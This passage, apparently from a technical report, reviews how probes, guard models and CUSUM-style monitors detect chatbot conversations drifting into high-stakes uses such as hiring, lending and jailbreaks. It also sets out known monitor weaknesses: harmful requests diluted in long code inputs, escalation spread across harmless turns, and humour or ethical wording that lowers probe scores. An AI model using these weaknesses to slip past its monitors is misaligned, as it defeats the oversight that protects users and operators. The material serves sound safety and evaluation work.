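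Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case of this in data from the same study. A word-based classifier and an activation probe had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.940 and 0.945. When Gao set each threshold to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the word-based classifier caught 38% of high-stakes texts and the probe caught 50%. Neither flagged more than 1% of ordinary texts.

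McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other classifiers could be used alone if false alarms directly affected users. They suggest that a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable when a flag only triggers another check, and the probes catch substantially more high-stakes conversations at those rates. A chatbot with a million ordinary conversations a day would then need 200,000 to 400,000 extra checks daily.

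### Local samples and cascades

A company can improve a probe by training it further on texts from the setting where it will be used. McKenzie and colleagues did this for the four test sets that had separate development data. Adding as few as 32 labelled texts, half of them high-stakes, raised the mean AUROC, and with more texts the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 local texts, probes trained on both the local and the invented texts did better than probes trained on the local texts alone. However, the researchers didn't fine-tune the language-model classifiers on the same texts, so the comparison may favour the probes.

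Collecting the 32 samples could take a lot of work because half of them have to be high-stakes. If one conversation in a thousand involves a decision about a job, a loan or a suspect, someone would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find 16. The company could instead search for words such as "candidate" or "shortlist", but it would then train the probe mainly on obvious cases.

The study also tested a cascade, in which a probe scored every text and only those with scores nearest the median went to a language model. For these texts, the final score was the average of the two classifiers' scores. The probe handled every text because it needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for running Llama-3.3-70B as a separate classifier.

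With the same amount of compute, the cascade generally had a higher AUROC than the language model alone, or it matched the language model with a third to half of the compute. For example, a cascade that sent 40% of the texts to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well as that model did when it scored all of them. Some language models improved the probe's results even though they were worse than the probe, which suggests that the probe and the language models made different mistakes. No cascade did better than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B used on every text.

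Sending the texts with scores near the median to the language model would not work for a real chatbot, and McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend it for deployment. In a test set that is half high-stakes, the probe's classifications are least certain near the median score. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is probably about a recipe or a piece of code, and almost all the high-stakes ones are near the top of the ranking. A company would have to send the highest-scoring conversations to the language model instead.

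In that arrangement, the language model never receives the conversations that the probe scored too low, so the cascade misses at least as many high-stakes conversations as the probe does. If the probe forwards 90% of high-stakes conversations and the language model recognises 80% of those, the cascade catches 72% and misses 28%. The language model does remove false alarms, which lets the company use a lower threshold for the probe.

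### Signal words, humour and mixed requests

The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find out what misleads the attention probe. In one, a user had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was "extremely wrong". The probe flagged the prompt as high-stakes, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases that suggest low stakes, such as "minor wound", sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious, probably because such words were common in the low-stakes training texts.

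Humour sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts too, and the probe could fail on requests that used ethical language for unethical purposes, such as "responsible money laundering". The researchers chose these prompts for their difficulty and give no error rates for them.

The mixed requests are the most relevant to drift. In one, a user asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. The harmless first part can lower the score for the whole prompt, unless the tokens of the harmful request have very high attention scores. In the Antwerp conversation, the ranking request at turn 8 follows a job advertisement, ten interview questions and three CVs. The request is also calm and polite, and contains no word like "emergency", so a probe that relies on alarming words would have very little to detect.

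### How the design affects the miss rate

The reported miss rates are probably too low because the researchers removed ambiguous texts from the test sets. They dropped every text that GPT-4o scored from 4 to 7 for stakes, and it might well have given a 5 or a 6 to the ranking of three applicants for a warehouse job.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be. It tested a different kind of probe, which detects prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads in order to hijack it). The median AUROC was 0.99 in the standard evaluation but fell to 0.87 when the ordinary texts were near-copies of the attacks without the injection. Training on such matched pairs raised it to 0.98 for applications included in the training data. The hiring equivalent would be to train on a recruiter's request to compare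 CVs alongside an almost identical request that isn't about choosing anyone.

The equal split between high-stakes and low-stakes texts does not by itself bias the miss rate, but it understates how much of a problem false alarms would be for a real chatbot.

The choice of ordinary texts has a less certain effect. Many of the ordinary texts in the test sets are medical reports or conversations about harm, which are harder to distinguish from high-stakes texts than a request for a pasta recipe would be. The same threshold might therefore produce fewer false alarms on real traffic. A company could then lower the threshold and miss fewer high-stakes conversations, so the reported miss rates may be too high in this respect. But this advantage could disappear for a product such as a chatbot for recruiters, which would receive many job advertisements and interview questions.

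The measured miss rates probably understate how often the probes would miss high-stakes conversations about employment, credit and law enforcement. Most of the test texts concern medicine, mental health or harm to others, and people often describe those stakes openly, with words for symptoms, injuries or threats. A ranking of job applicants can affect someone's livelihood without containing any such words. Of the six test sets, ToolACE may be the closest to office use because it includes more routine business tasks, and it was one of the sets on which the probes did worse.

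The study's use of complete texts probably has the same effect. A classifier that reads the whole Antwerp conversation can use the ranking request and the chatbot's answer, but neither is available at turn 7. The study reports whether a classifier flagged a text, but not when it could first have done so. Scoring a conversation after every turn would fix this but create more chances for a false alarm. Gao calculates that if a classifier wrongly flags 5% of ordinary items, and the errors are independent, ten items produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Errors within one conversation are likely to be related, which would lower that figure.

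Results at a 1% false-alarm rate are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers usually set the threshold using the scores of the ordinary test texts, whereas a company has to choose its threshold beforehand. The results are also imprecise when the test set is small. MTS Dialog has only 43 ordinary texts, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and one unusually high score can determine the result.

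Together, these choices make 57% and 45% more likely to be too low than too high for ordinary conversations that drift into hiring, lending or police work. The size of the difference is unknown. The classifiers in the study are also dated, and the best models of late 2026 would probably misclassify fewer texts.

### Repeats of the test in 2026

Three papers from October 2026 reuse the study's data. Gao's gives the most useful figures for a regulator, because Gao fixed the thresholds before the test. Judging by the sample sizes and the method of analysis, Gao appears to have tested on the 604 medical reports, the set on which the original probes did best. The strongest classifier combined words with activations and had an AUROC of 0.957.

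| Intended limit on false positives | Actual false-positive rate | High-stakes texts caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 64% | 36% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 74% | 26% |

The actual false-positive rates are far below the limits because Gao had only 69 ordinary texts to set the thresholds. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate would stay under 5%, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among all 69. With fewer than 59 texts, no threshold would have met that standard. A company with thousands of ordinary conversations could meet it with a lower threshold and would miss fewer high-stakes conversations.

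*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained new probes on Gemma-3-27B with texts written by four language models, including the recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and tested them on four of the original six test sets. With 590 training texts, the mean AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 when the instructions for writing the texts only defined high stakes, and 0.93 to 0.95 when they also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Adding more texts of the same kind helped little after the first 110 to 170.

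With the detailed instructions, the average AUROC was at least 0.96 on the chatbot conversations and both medical sets but only 0.82 on ToolACE. Training on real examples from the test sources raised the mean to 0.98, so the activations contained enough information to separate the texts, and the weakness was in the invented training data. This is encouraging for a company that can describe how recruiters use its chatbot, but Checkervarty does not report miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

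Bajwa and Poesio (2026) got much worse results in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,500 of the original invented texts per class. Its AUROC was 0.996 on similar invented texts but only 0.755 on the Anthropic chatbot conversations, where the original probe on the 70-billion-parameter model reached about 0.95. A probe that took a plain average did slightly better, at 0.774.

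Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but it probably explains only part of it, because McKenzie and colleagues' own probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model had an average AUROC of 0.887 over the six test sets. The repeat also used less training data, a different layer and a compressed version of the model, and it excluded the formatting tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Any of these differences might have contributed. Whatever the cause, a company cannot assume that its own probe will match a published AUROC, even with the same training texts.

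None of these papers tests any of the strongest models of 2026 as a guard model. Prompting one of them would be the obvious choice for the second stage of a cascade, but nobody appears to have published the miss rate of such a model on this data.

### Tests on employment, credit and policing

Some tests use text about hiring, finance and the AI Act, but they measure whether a guard model detects rule-breaking rather than high stakes. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents and had language models write texts that broke each rule. The human resources rules cover things such as discriminatory hiring and breaches of privacy, and the finance rules cover fraud and money laundering. For each text that broke a rule, a language model also wrote one on the same topic that complied with it.

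The researchers tested 19 guard models. The miss rates below are for four of them, and the human resources column covers rules from service companies such as Microsoft.

| Guard model | EU AI Act | Human resources | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 21% | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 42% | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 96% | 76% | 39% | 34% |
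| OmniMod API (OpenAI) | 91% | 94% | 91% | 95% |

Granite Guardian had the lowest miss rate of the 19 models on the AI Act texts, partly because it flagged so many of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 67.9 out of 100, which implies that roughly four in ten of its flags were wrong. Two of the 19 models caught none of the AI Act violations. Many guard models target general harms such as violence and hate speech, so a company that already runs one cannot assume it covers employment or credit.

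A guard model could score perfectly on this test and still fail to detect high-stakes use. The manager's request to rank three applicants breaks no obvious rule about discrimination or privacy, so a guard model that follows these rules should allow it. A high-stakes classifier should flag it, because the legal duties apply even when the selection is lawful. A company could reuse the test's topics and some of its safe texts, but it would have to relabel them.

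Specialised training seems to help with detecting financial violations. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with about 8 billion parameters that reached an F1 score of 87.7 on requests involving credit violations and lending fraud. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model with roughly 50 times as many parameters, scored 75.8. *ExpGuard* (2026) uses a similar approach for finance, healthcare and law, with 58,928 labelled prompts, because general guard models often perform poorly on technical language in those fields. Both guard models detect harmful or non-compliant content, so they would classify a loan officer's ordinary question about whether a borrower can afford a loan as acceptable.

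Classifying conversations by purpose is closer to what is needed. *Safety Nudges* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to assign each chat to a topic, then used a second prompt to pick out subjects such as legal and financial advice. The model received all of the user's messages but none of the chatbot's replies, and gave the whole conversation one dominant purpose, using the most recent purpose only to break a tie. Under these instructions, the Antwerp conversation could easily count as help with writing, since the manager spends most of it on an advertisement, interview questions and the layout of CVs, and the label would then not reflect the ranking.

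No published test appears to cover lawful police use of a chatbot, such as assessing a suspect from a case file.

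## Tests on long and changing conversations

Detecting when a conversation becomes high-stakes is harder than scoring a finished conversation, because the classifier must decide again after every turn, using only the turns so far. Each decision is another chance of a false alarm. The evidence also builds up slowly. In the Antwerp conversation, none of the first six messages would justify an alarm on its own. As a conversation grows, the old messages make up more of the text, so a new request may barely change the score.

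### How false alarms add up

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary turns and its errors on different turns are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99^20 = 18% of ordinary 20-turn conversations. To keep the rate for the whole conversation at 1%, the company needs a per-turn rate p for which (1 − p)^20 = 0.99, which is about 0.05%. At that per-turn rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe would miss more than the 57% of high-stakes texts that it missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

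The true figure may be lower because errors within one conversation are usually related. Gao shows that if the error rate per turn is p, the rate for n turns lies between p and n × p, however the errors are related. It equals p if the errors all fall in the same conversations, and n × p if no conversation contains two. With a 1% rate per turn, the rate for 20 turns could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, so a company has to measure it on whole conversations.

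Long conversations are also more likely than short ones to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.25% in a 5-turn conversation and 9.5% in a 200-turn one. Using the same threshold for every conversation would mostly inconvenience people who keep one chat going all day.

### Turn or conversation as the unit

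These rates depend on whether the company counts false alarms by turn or by conversation. If a flag puts a warning on the user's screen, counting turns makes sense because every false flag interrupts someone. Counting conversations makes more sense if a flag sends the chat to a reviewer, who reads it once no matter how many turns the classifier flagged.

The choice of unit can greatly change the result. In one test, Gao used a probe to predict whether AI agents would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in their material. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then treated ten attempts at the same task as one unit and set the threshold to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which an agent carried out the instructions at least once.

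A company that measures false alarms per conversation can set its threshold without assuming that turns in the same conversation are independent. It scores every turn in a sample of ordinary conversations, keeps the highest score from each conversation, and picks a threshold that few of these scores exceed. By Gao's formula, it needs at least 299 ordinary conversations to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would trigger a false alarm. Showing that the rate per turn is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent turns, and 20 turns from the same conversation don't count as 20 independent ones.

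Counting by conversation can hide late alarms, so testers should also report the delay (the number of turns from the onset to the first flag). A delay of one turn, from turn 7 to turn 8, may still be acceptable if the classifier scores the manager's message before the chatbot answers it.

### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, when they looked for ways to detect as soon as possible that a production process had gone wrong. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) traces the field to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and recommends the field's methods for monitoring language models. Xie mainly discusses changes in a deployed system, but the same methods can work within a single conversation.

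The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts from the likelihood ratio of each turn, which is how probable the turn's score would be in high-stakes use divided by how probable it would be in ordinary use. If 12% of high-stakes turns and 2% of ordinary turns get scores in a certain band, a score in that band has a ratio of 6. CUSUM adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

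S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of turn t), with S_0 = 0

It raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. The ratios below are invented for the Antwerp conversation.

| Turn | Request | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm | Total S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tidy up the job advertisement | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Make it shorter and friendlier | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Usual pay in the region | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
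| 4 | Ten interview questions | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Three CVs in the same layout | 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Two-line summaries | 3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 | Anything that should worry an employer | 6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | Rank the three applicants | 20 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at turn 7, although that turn contributes only 1.8. Without the floor at zero, the harmless editing in turns 1 to 3 would have brought the sum to −3.9, and it would have reached only 3.5 by turn 8, too low for an alarm.

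A threshold of 2.5 would trigger the alarm earlier, at turn 6. But a careers adviser preparing three students for mock interviews might send the same first six messages and then ask for help with a room booking. Her total would peak at 2.6, which would cause a false alarm at a threshold of 2.5 but not at 4.

The threshold b also limits false alarms. In an ordinary conversation, a sum that starts at a given turn has at most an e^−b chance of ever reaching b. A conversation of 20 turns has 20 possible starting points, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 20 × e^−b. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires a threshold of about 7.6. The Antwerp total is 7.4 after the ranking request, so the classifier would miss that conversation. A 5% guarantee requires a threshold of about 6, which the total passes at turn 8. The bound is cautious, and a company that measured its actual false-alarm rate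 could probably use a lower threshold. Still, raising the threshold delays the alarm. If a drift adds 1 to the total per turn, the total takes five turns longer to reach 7.6 than 2.5.

The guarantee assumes that the likelihood ratios are correct and account for earlier turns. Xie warns that the turns of a chat are not independent, since users adapt to earlier replies. Scoring the whole history at each turn makes this worse, because the three CVs would raise the scores for turns 5, 6, 7 and 8, and CUSUM would count the same evidence four times.

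CUSUM also needs a baseline of ordinary turns. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a monitor that couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, because it had to fill a window of 20 turns and then ignored the next 20 values. The researchers later used CUSUM with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline and introduced an artificial change at turn 31. CUSUM detected the change by turn 33 in 45% of sequences when it was small and in nearly all when it was larger. Neither version would help with a conversation of eight turns, or with a recruiter who pastes in many CVs at turn 1. In those cases, the baseline has to come from other people's ordinary conversations.

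### CUSUM on attacks spread over several turns

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user spreads a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. Its main measure was the lead, the number of turns by which the alarm came before the model's first harmful reply. In the Antwerp conversation, the corresponding reply is the ranking at turn 8, so an alarm at turn 7 would have a lead of 1.

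SafeDream computes a risk score for each turn from a language model's activations and adds up the scores with CUSUM. When the total is high but below the threshold, it simulates eight continuations in which the user is an attacker and eight in which the user is harmless. A large difference between the two sets triggers an early alarm. The researchers also removed one part at a time to measure its effect.

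| Version | Attacks missed | False-positive rate | Average lead (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.3% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 24.6% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

CUSUM cut false alarms by more than 40%, but it nearly doubled the misses and delayed the average alarm by about a third of a turn. Five guard models that scored each turn separately had false-positive rates of 15% to 22%, and on average their alarms came after the harmful reply. The comparison probably favours SafeDream because the researchers trained it on other conversations from the same benchmark.

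Yan and colleagues' version of CUSUM might work less well on long chats. At each turn, they add the log-odds of the risk score minus the average log-odds for ordinary conversations, instead of a log-likelihood ratio. Ordinary turns therefore add zero on average, and since the total can't go below zero, it tends to rise over a long ordinary chat. A true log-likelihood ratio prevents this because it averages less than zero on ordinary turns. Conversations in the main benchmark averaged about five turns, probably too few for the problem to appear.

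### How much of the conversation to score

At each turn, the company can have the classifier score the last message, the whole history or a sliding window of recent turns. The table shows each option applied to turn 8 of the Antwerp conversation.

| Text scored | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | Two interviews, three unnamed things, best first | No sign that the three things are job applicants |
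| Whole history | Everything from the advertisement to the ranking request | Seven earlier turns dilute the request |
| Last three turns | The summaries, the question about worries and the ranking request | Loses the CVs |

The window works here because it still includes the chatbot's reply at turn 6, which has summaries that identify the applicants. If the manager had spent the next ten turns on a holiday rota before asking for the ranking, the window would contain nothing about the applicants.

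Scoring the whole history also takes a lot of computation, as Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. A standard language model compares every token with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, each layer makes about 37.7 million comparisons. Processing each turn separately reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. Hu and colleagues do this, then combine the summaries of the turns with a small second network that can also look up individual words.

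On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, their classifier missed 7.9% of jailbreaks, and 95.9% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score was higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative they tried, and its false-positive rate was half as high. These results are for whole conversations, so they don't show how early the classifier could have flagged a jailbreak. The classifier also cuts each turn off after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which would discard most of the three CVs at turn 5.

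### Short, multi-turn and long inputs to Gemini

The most detailed comparison of conversation lengths is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study of requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used separate texts for training, setting thresholds and the final test. Some kinds of text appeared only in the final test.

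| Kind of text | Training | Setting the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary requests | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |

Hard negatives are ordinary texts that closely resemble attacks. The multi-turn ones are invented conversations about security that seem to be heading towards an attack but never become malicious. The multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions and escalate until they are openly malicious. The long attacks hide a short harmful request before, after or between large collections of code. The long ordinary requests, built in much the same way, average more than 900,000 tokens.

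The researchers set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a miss. The table gives results for five of the 16 classifiers they tested.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Plain attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
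| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The plain attention probe misses most long attacks because of dilution. An attention probe gives each token a share of the total weight, so a harmful request's share shrinks as other tokens are added. In an invented example, a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with 403 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request gets 89% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens but only 0.9% among 900,000, where the probe's score depends almost entirely on the code.

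The selected probe avoids this by sliding a ten-token window along the text. It calculates a weighted average within each window and uses the highest average as its score, so extra code elsewhere cannot dilute the request. However, each window adds another chance of a false alarm. The selected probe flagged only 1.2% of long ordinary requests, but a related design that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82%. Training an attention probe directly on long texts reduced its misses on long attacks to 1.3% but was 22 times as expensive.

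The selected probe had more trouble with multi-turn attacks than with long ones, even though the researchers trained it on multi-turn attacks and not on long ones. A long attack contains one explicit request that fits in a few windows, whereas a multi-turn attack may depend on several messages. The probe still gets some information from earlier turns, because Gemini's activations for each token reflect the text before it. But the pattern that indicates harm may change during the conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's internal signs of harm shift as a conversation goes on and often differ from those for single prompts. They also become easier to separate later in the conversation, which is little help to a classifier that has to detect an attack early.

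None of the 16 classifiers kept both multi-turn error rates, for missed attacks and wrongly flagged hard negatives, below 19%. The linear probe with a running average missed only 5.4% of the attacks but flagged three-quarters of the hard negatives. The percentages imply that there were only 61 hard negatives, so the rates for them are imprecise. The selected probe wrongly flagged seven, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

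For a company that wants to detect hiring decisions, 26.3% is probably a more relevant miss rate than 8.6% or 3.0%, although the same probe missed even more requests that a language model had disguised as stories. The study scored each conversation as a single input and does not report detection delay. It also tested probes only on what users send, not on a model's partly written output. A probe might therefore recognise the manager's request at turn 8, but there is no evidence on whether it could interrupt the chatbot while it writes the ranking.

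### Waiting one more turn

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) studied the decision between raising an alarm and waiting. The task was to predict, comment by comment, whether an online debate would end in a personal attack. The debates came from Change My View, a Reddit forum, and the labels came from its moderators. Nine volunteers did the same task as a game in which they could either raise an alarm or reveal the next comment.

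In their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate overall as the best model. They raised false alarms on 15.6% of the calm conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model, but missed 44% of the conversations that ended in an attack. By the model's own estimates, the conversations were less tense when the volunteers raised alarms than when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply waiting for more tension. They chose moments when the tension was less likely to ease right away. The estimated risk fell with the very next comment after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. Kim and colleagues then had a language model simulate possible next comments, and held back the alarm if the debate seemed likely to calm down. This substantially reduced false alarms without making the predictions less accurate.

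Waiting would make sense at turn 5 of the Antwerp conversation, since many people who paste in CVs only want them in the same layout. At turn 7 it could be a serious mistake, because the next message asks for the ranking. A company could wait before showing a warning but send an uncertain case for review at once, since it can withdraw the case if the conversation turns out to be harmless. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) proposes a measure that gives a model credit for correcting a wrong early forecast.

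A graded scale allows a mild response before a strong one. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rate the conversation at every turn from 1 (harmless) to 5 (openly harmful). At a rating of 3, which means the conversation is heading in a harmful direction, the model gives a limited answer instead of refusing. Before rating, it assesses both an innocent and a hostile explanation of what the user wants. To create the training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each conversation after every user message, without showing it the later messages. On a similar scale for hiring, turn 7 might get a 3, and the chatbot could mention the gap in Vos's CV but ask how the manager plans to use the information.

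A company can also choose how far ahead the classifier should predict. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that predicts whether AI agents will fail at tasks such as web browsing and customer service. With false alarms allowed on about 10% of successful runs, the classifier missed between 7% and 44% of the failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Training it to predict further ahead produced earlier warnings, but on some benchmarks it then caught fewer failures. Several simpler methods caught most of the failures on three of the four benchmarks, but only just before the run ended, when it may be too late to intervene.

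### Locating the onset

Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, measured how closely a classifier can locate the point where a dialogue goes off course. They had two copies of a language model play customer and assistant in customer-service tasks, such as booking a flat viewing. They then replayed each dialogue and, at a chosen point, secretly told the assistant to do something else, such as skip steps or pursue a different goal. This produced 36,278 dialogues, most of which have a known point where the deviation begins.

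The turn-by-turn detectors sort each message by its role in the dialogue, learn which roles usually follow one another, and flag the first unlikely sequence. On average, their flags were off by about two messages, or roughly one turn (a message and its reply). They flagged 93% to 95% of the altered dialogues but also 12% to 16% of the normal ones, although the researchers had set the thresholds to flag about 5% of the training dialogues.

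Language models that received the complete dialogue did worse than the detectors, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.5 messages. The strongest matched the detectors only when the researchers also supplied the procedure the assistant was supposed to follow. People did fairly well at marking where the altered behaviour began, coming within one assistant turn in 77% of cases.

However, the detectors depend on conversations following a routine. Booking a viewing has a usual order of steps, but someone using a general-purpose chatbot may switch from a job advertisement to a recipe at any time. The detectors also did worse when the change was subtle. When the assistant kept its original goal but had a second, interfering one, such as confirming every detail, the average error rose to about four messages. A conversation that drifts into hiring is probably closer to this case, because every step fits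 the general task of filling a job.

### Why scripted escalations are easier

Most of these tests use conversations that language models generated for the purpose, which can contain clues that real conversations lack. For example, in *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) trained classifiers on 7,525 automated jailbreak attempts to separate successful attempts from failed ones by how the conversation moved between topics. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but this mostly reflected conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

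That task differs from separating attacks from ordinary chats, but the same problem could affect any test in which high-stakes and ordinary conversations typically differ in length. Yan and colleagues sensibly guarded against this by creating an ordinary conversation for each attack, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns.

Scripts also tend to move steadily towards their goal, and the last step is usually obvious. *CivicShield* (2026) tests a defence for government chatbots. In attacks that escalated quickly, the alarm came on average at turn 4.8 of 11.6, well before the harmful request at turns 9 to 12. In attacks that drifted slowly, it came on average at turn 11.7 of 20.6, once enough security-related words had appeared. A hiring conversation may never contain such words. Real conversations can also approach a sensitive subject and then move away from it. Kim and colleagues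 preferred the Reddit debates to a similar set from Wikipedia because the Wikipedia set contains few conversations that become tense and then recover. It excludes any conversation with a rude comment before the final one.

Honest users may be easier to detect in one respect, because unlike the scripted attackers they have no reason to hide what they want. The manager, for example, might write "rank these applicants". But she also has no reason to make the change noticeable, and careful readers disagree about whether it happens at turn 6, 7 or 8. A fair test would pair conversations like hers with ordinary ones of the same length that contain the same CVs, such as the careers adviser's, and would report both the detection delay and the false alarms per conversation.

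## What out-of-distribution benchmarks can and cannot tell

A classifier on a real chatbot will eventually receive text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call such text out-of-distribution (OOD) and study two separate problems: identifying that an input is unfamiliar (OOD detection) and classifying an unfamiliar input correctly (OOD generalisation).

Benchmarks give little support for using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to catch drift, except in narrow products. The approach assumes that a request to rank job applicants will stand out from requests for recipes and holiday plans. Generalisation matters for any high-stakes classifier, but the usual way of testing it greatly overestimates performance.

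### Three scores for unfamiliar text

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors reuse a classifier built for another task. Suppose a travel company's chatbot uses a classifier to sort requests into flights, hotels and car hire. The classifier turns each request into a list of features, h, then computes a raw score, z, for each category.

The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax formula turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the detector flags a request if even the highest probability is low:

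probability of category k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

The energy score uses the same raw scores but skips the division, so it also reflects how large they are overall. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar request, because no category received a high raw score:

energy = −log(sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

Distance scores use the features instead. The developer averages the features of the training requests in each category to find its centre, μ_k, and the detector measures how far a new request is from the nearest centre. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less if that feature normally varies a lot. If we ignore correlations between features, and σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i, the formula is:

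distance to category k = √(sum over features i of (h_i − μ_k,i)² / σ_i²)

The numbers below are invented. The distances use two features, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The request about applicants differs from the nearest centre by 3 on the first feature and 4 on the second, so its distance is √(9/1 + 16/4), or about 3.6.

| Request | Raw scores (flights, hotels, cars) | Highest probability | Energy | Distance |
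|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight to Oslo | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | −6.0 | 0.7 |
| Change my flight and my hotel | 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | −5.7 | 1.4 |
| Rank these three applicants | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | −1.6 | 3.6 |

The softmax score gets this wrong. The second request is ordinary, but it belongs to two categories, so its highest probability is lower than that of the third request, about applicants. Any threshold that rejects the third request therefore also rejects the second. Energy and distance scores both separate the second request from the third.

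If someone asked a flight-booking bot to rank applicants for a job as a flight attendant, the word "flight" might produce the same raw scores as a request to book a flight to Oslo. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this. A classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both, and it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. When they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

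The Mahalanobis distance also worked better, by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, when it used only the most relevant features. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one set of images made detection worse on others. A company that has examples of what it wants to catch could use them to train an ordinary classifier instead.

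### Out-of-scope requests in dialogue

The OOD benchmarks closest to drift detection test whether customer-service bots recognise requests they don't support. The best known, CLINC150 (2019), has 150 kinds of supported request in ten domains, such as banking and travel, plus a set of out-of-scope requests. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested three classifiers on 4,500 supported and 1,000 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. They report recall and F1 scores, which imply the false-positive rates in the last column.

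| Classifier | Out-of-scope requests missed | Supported requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 63.6% | about 1% |
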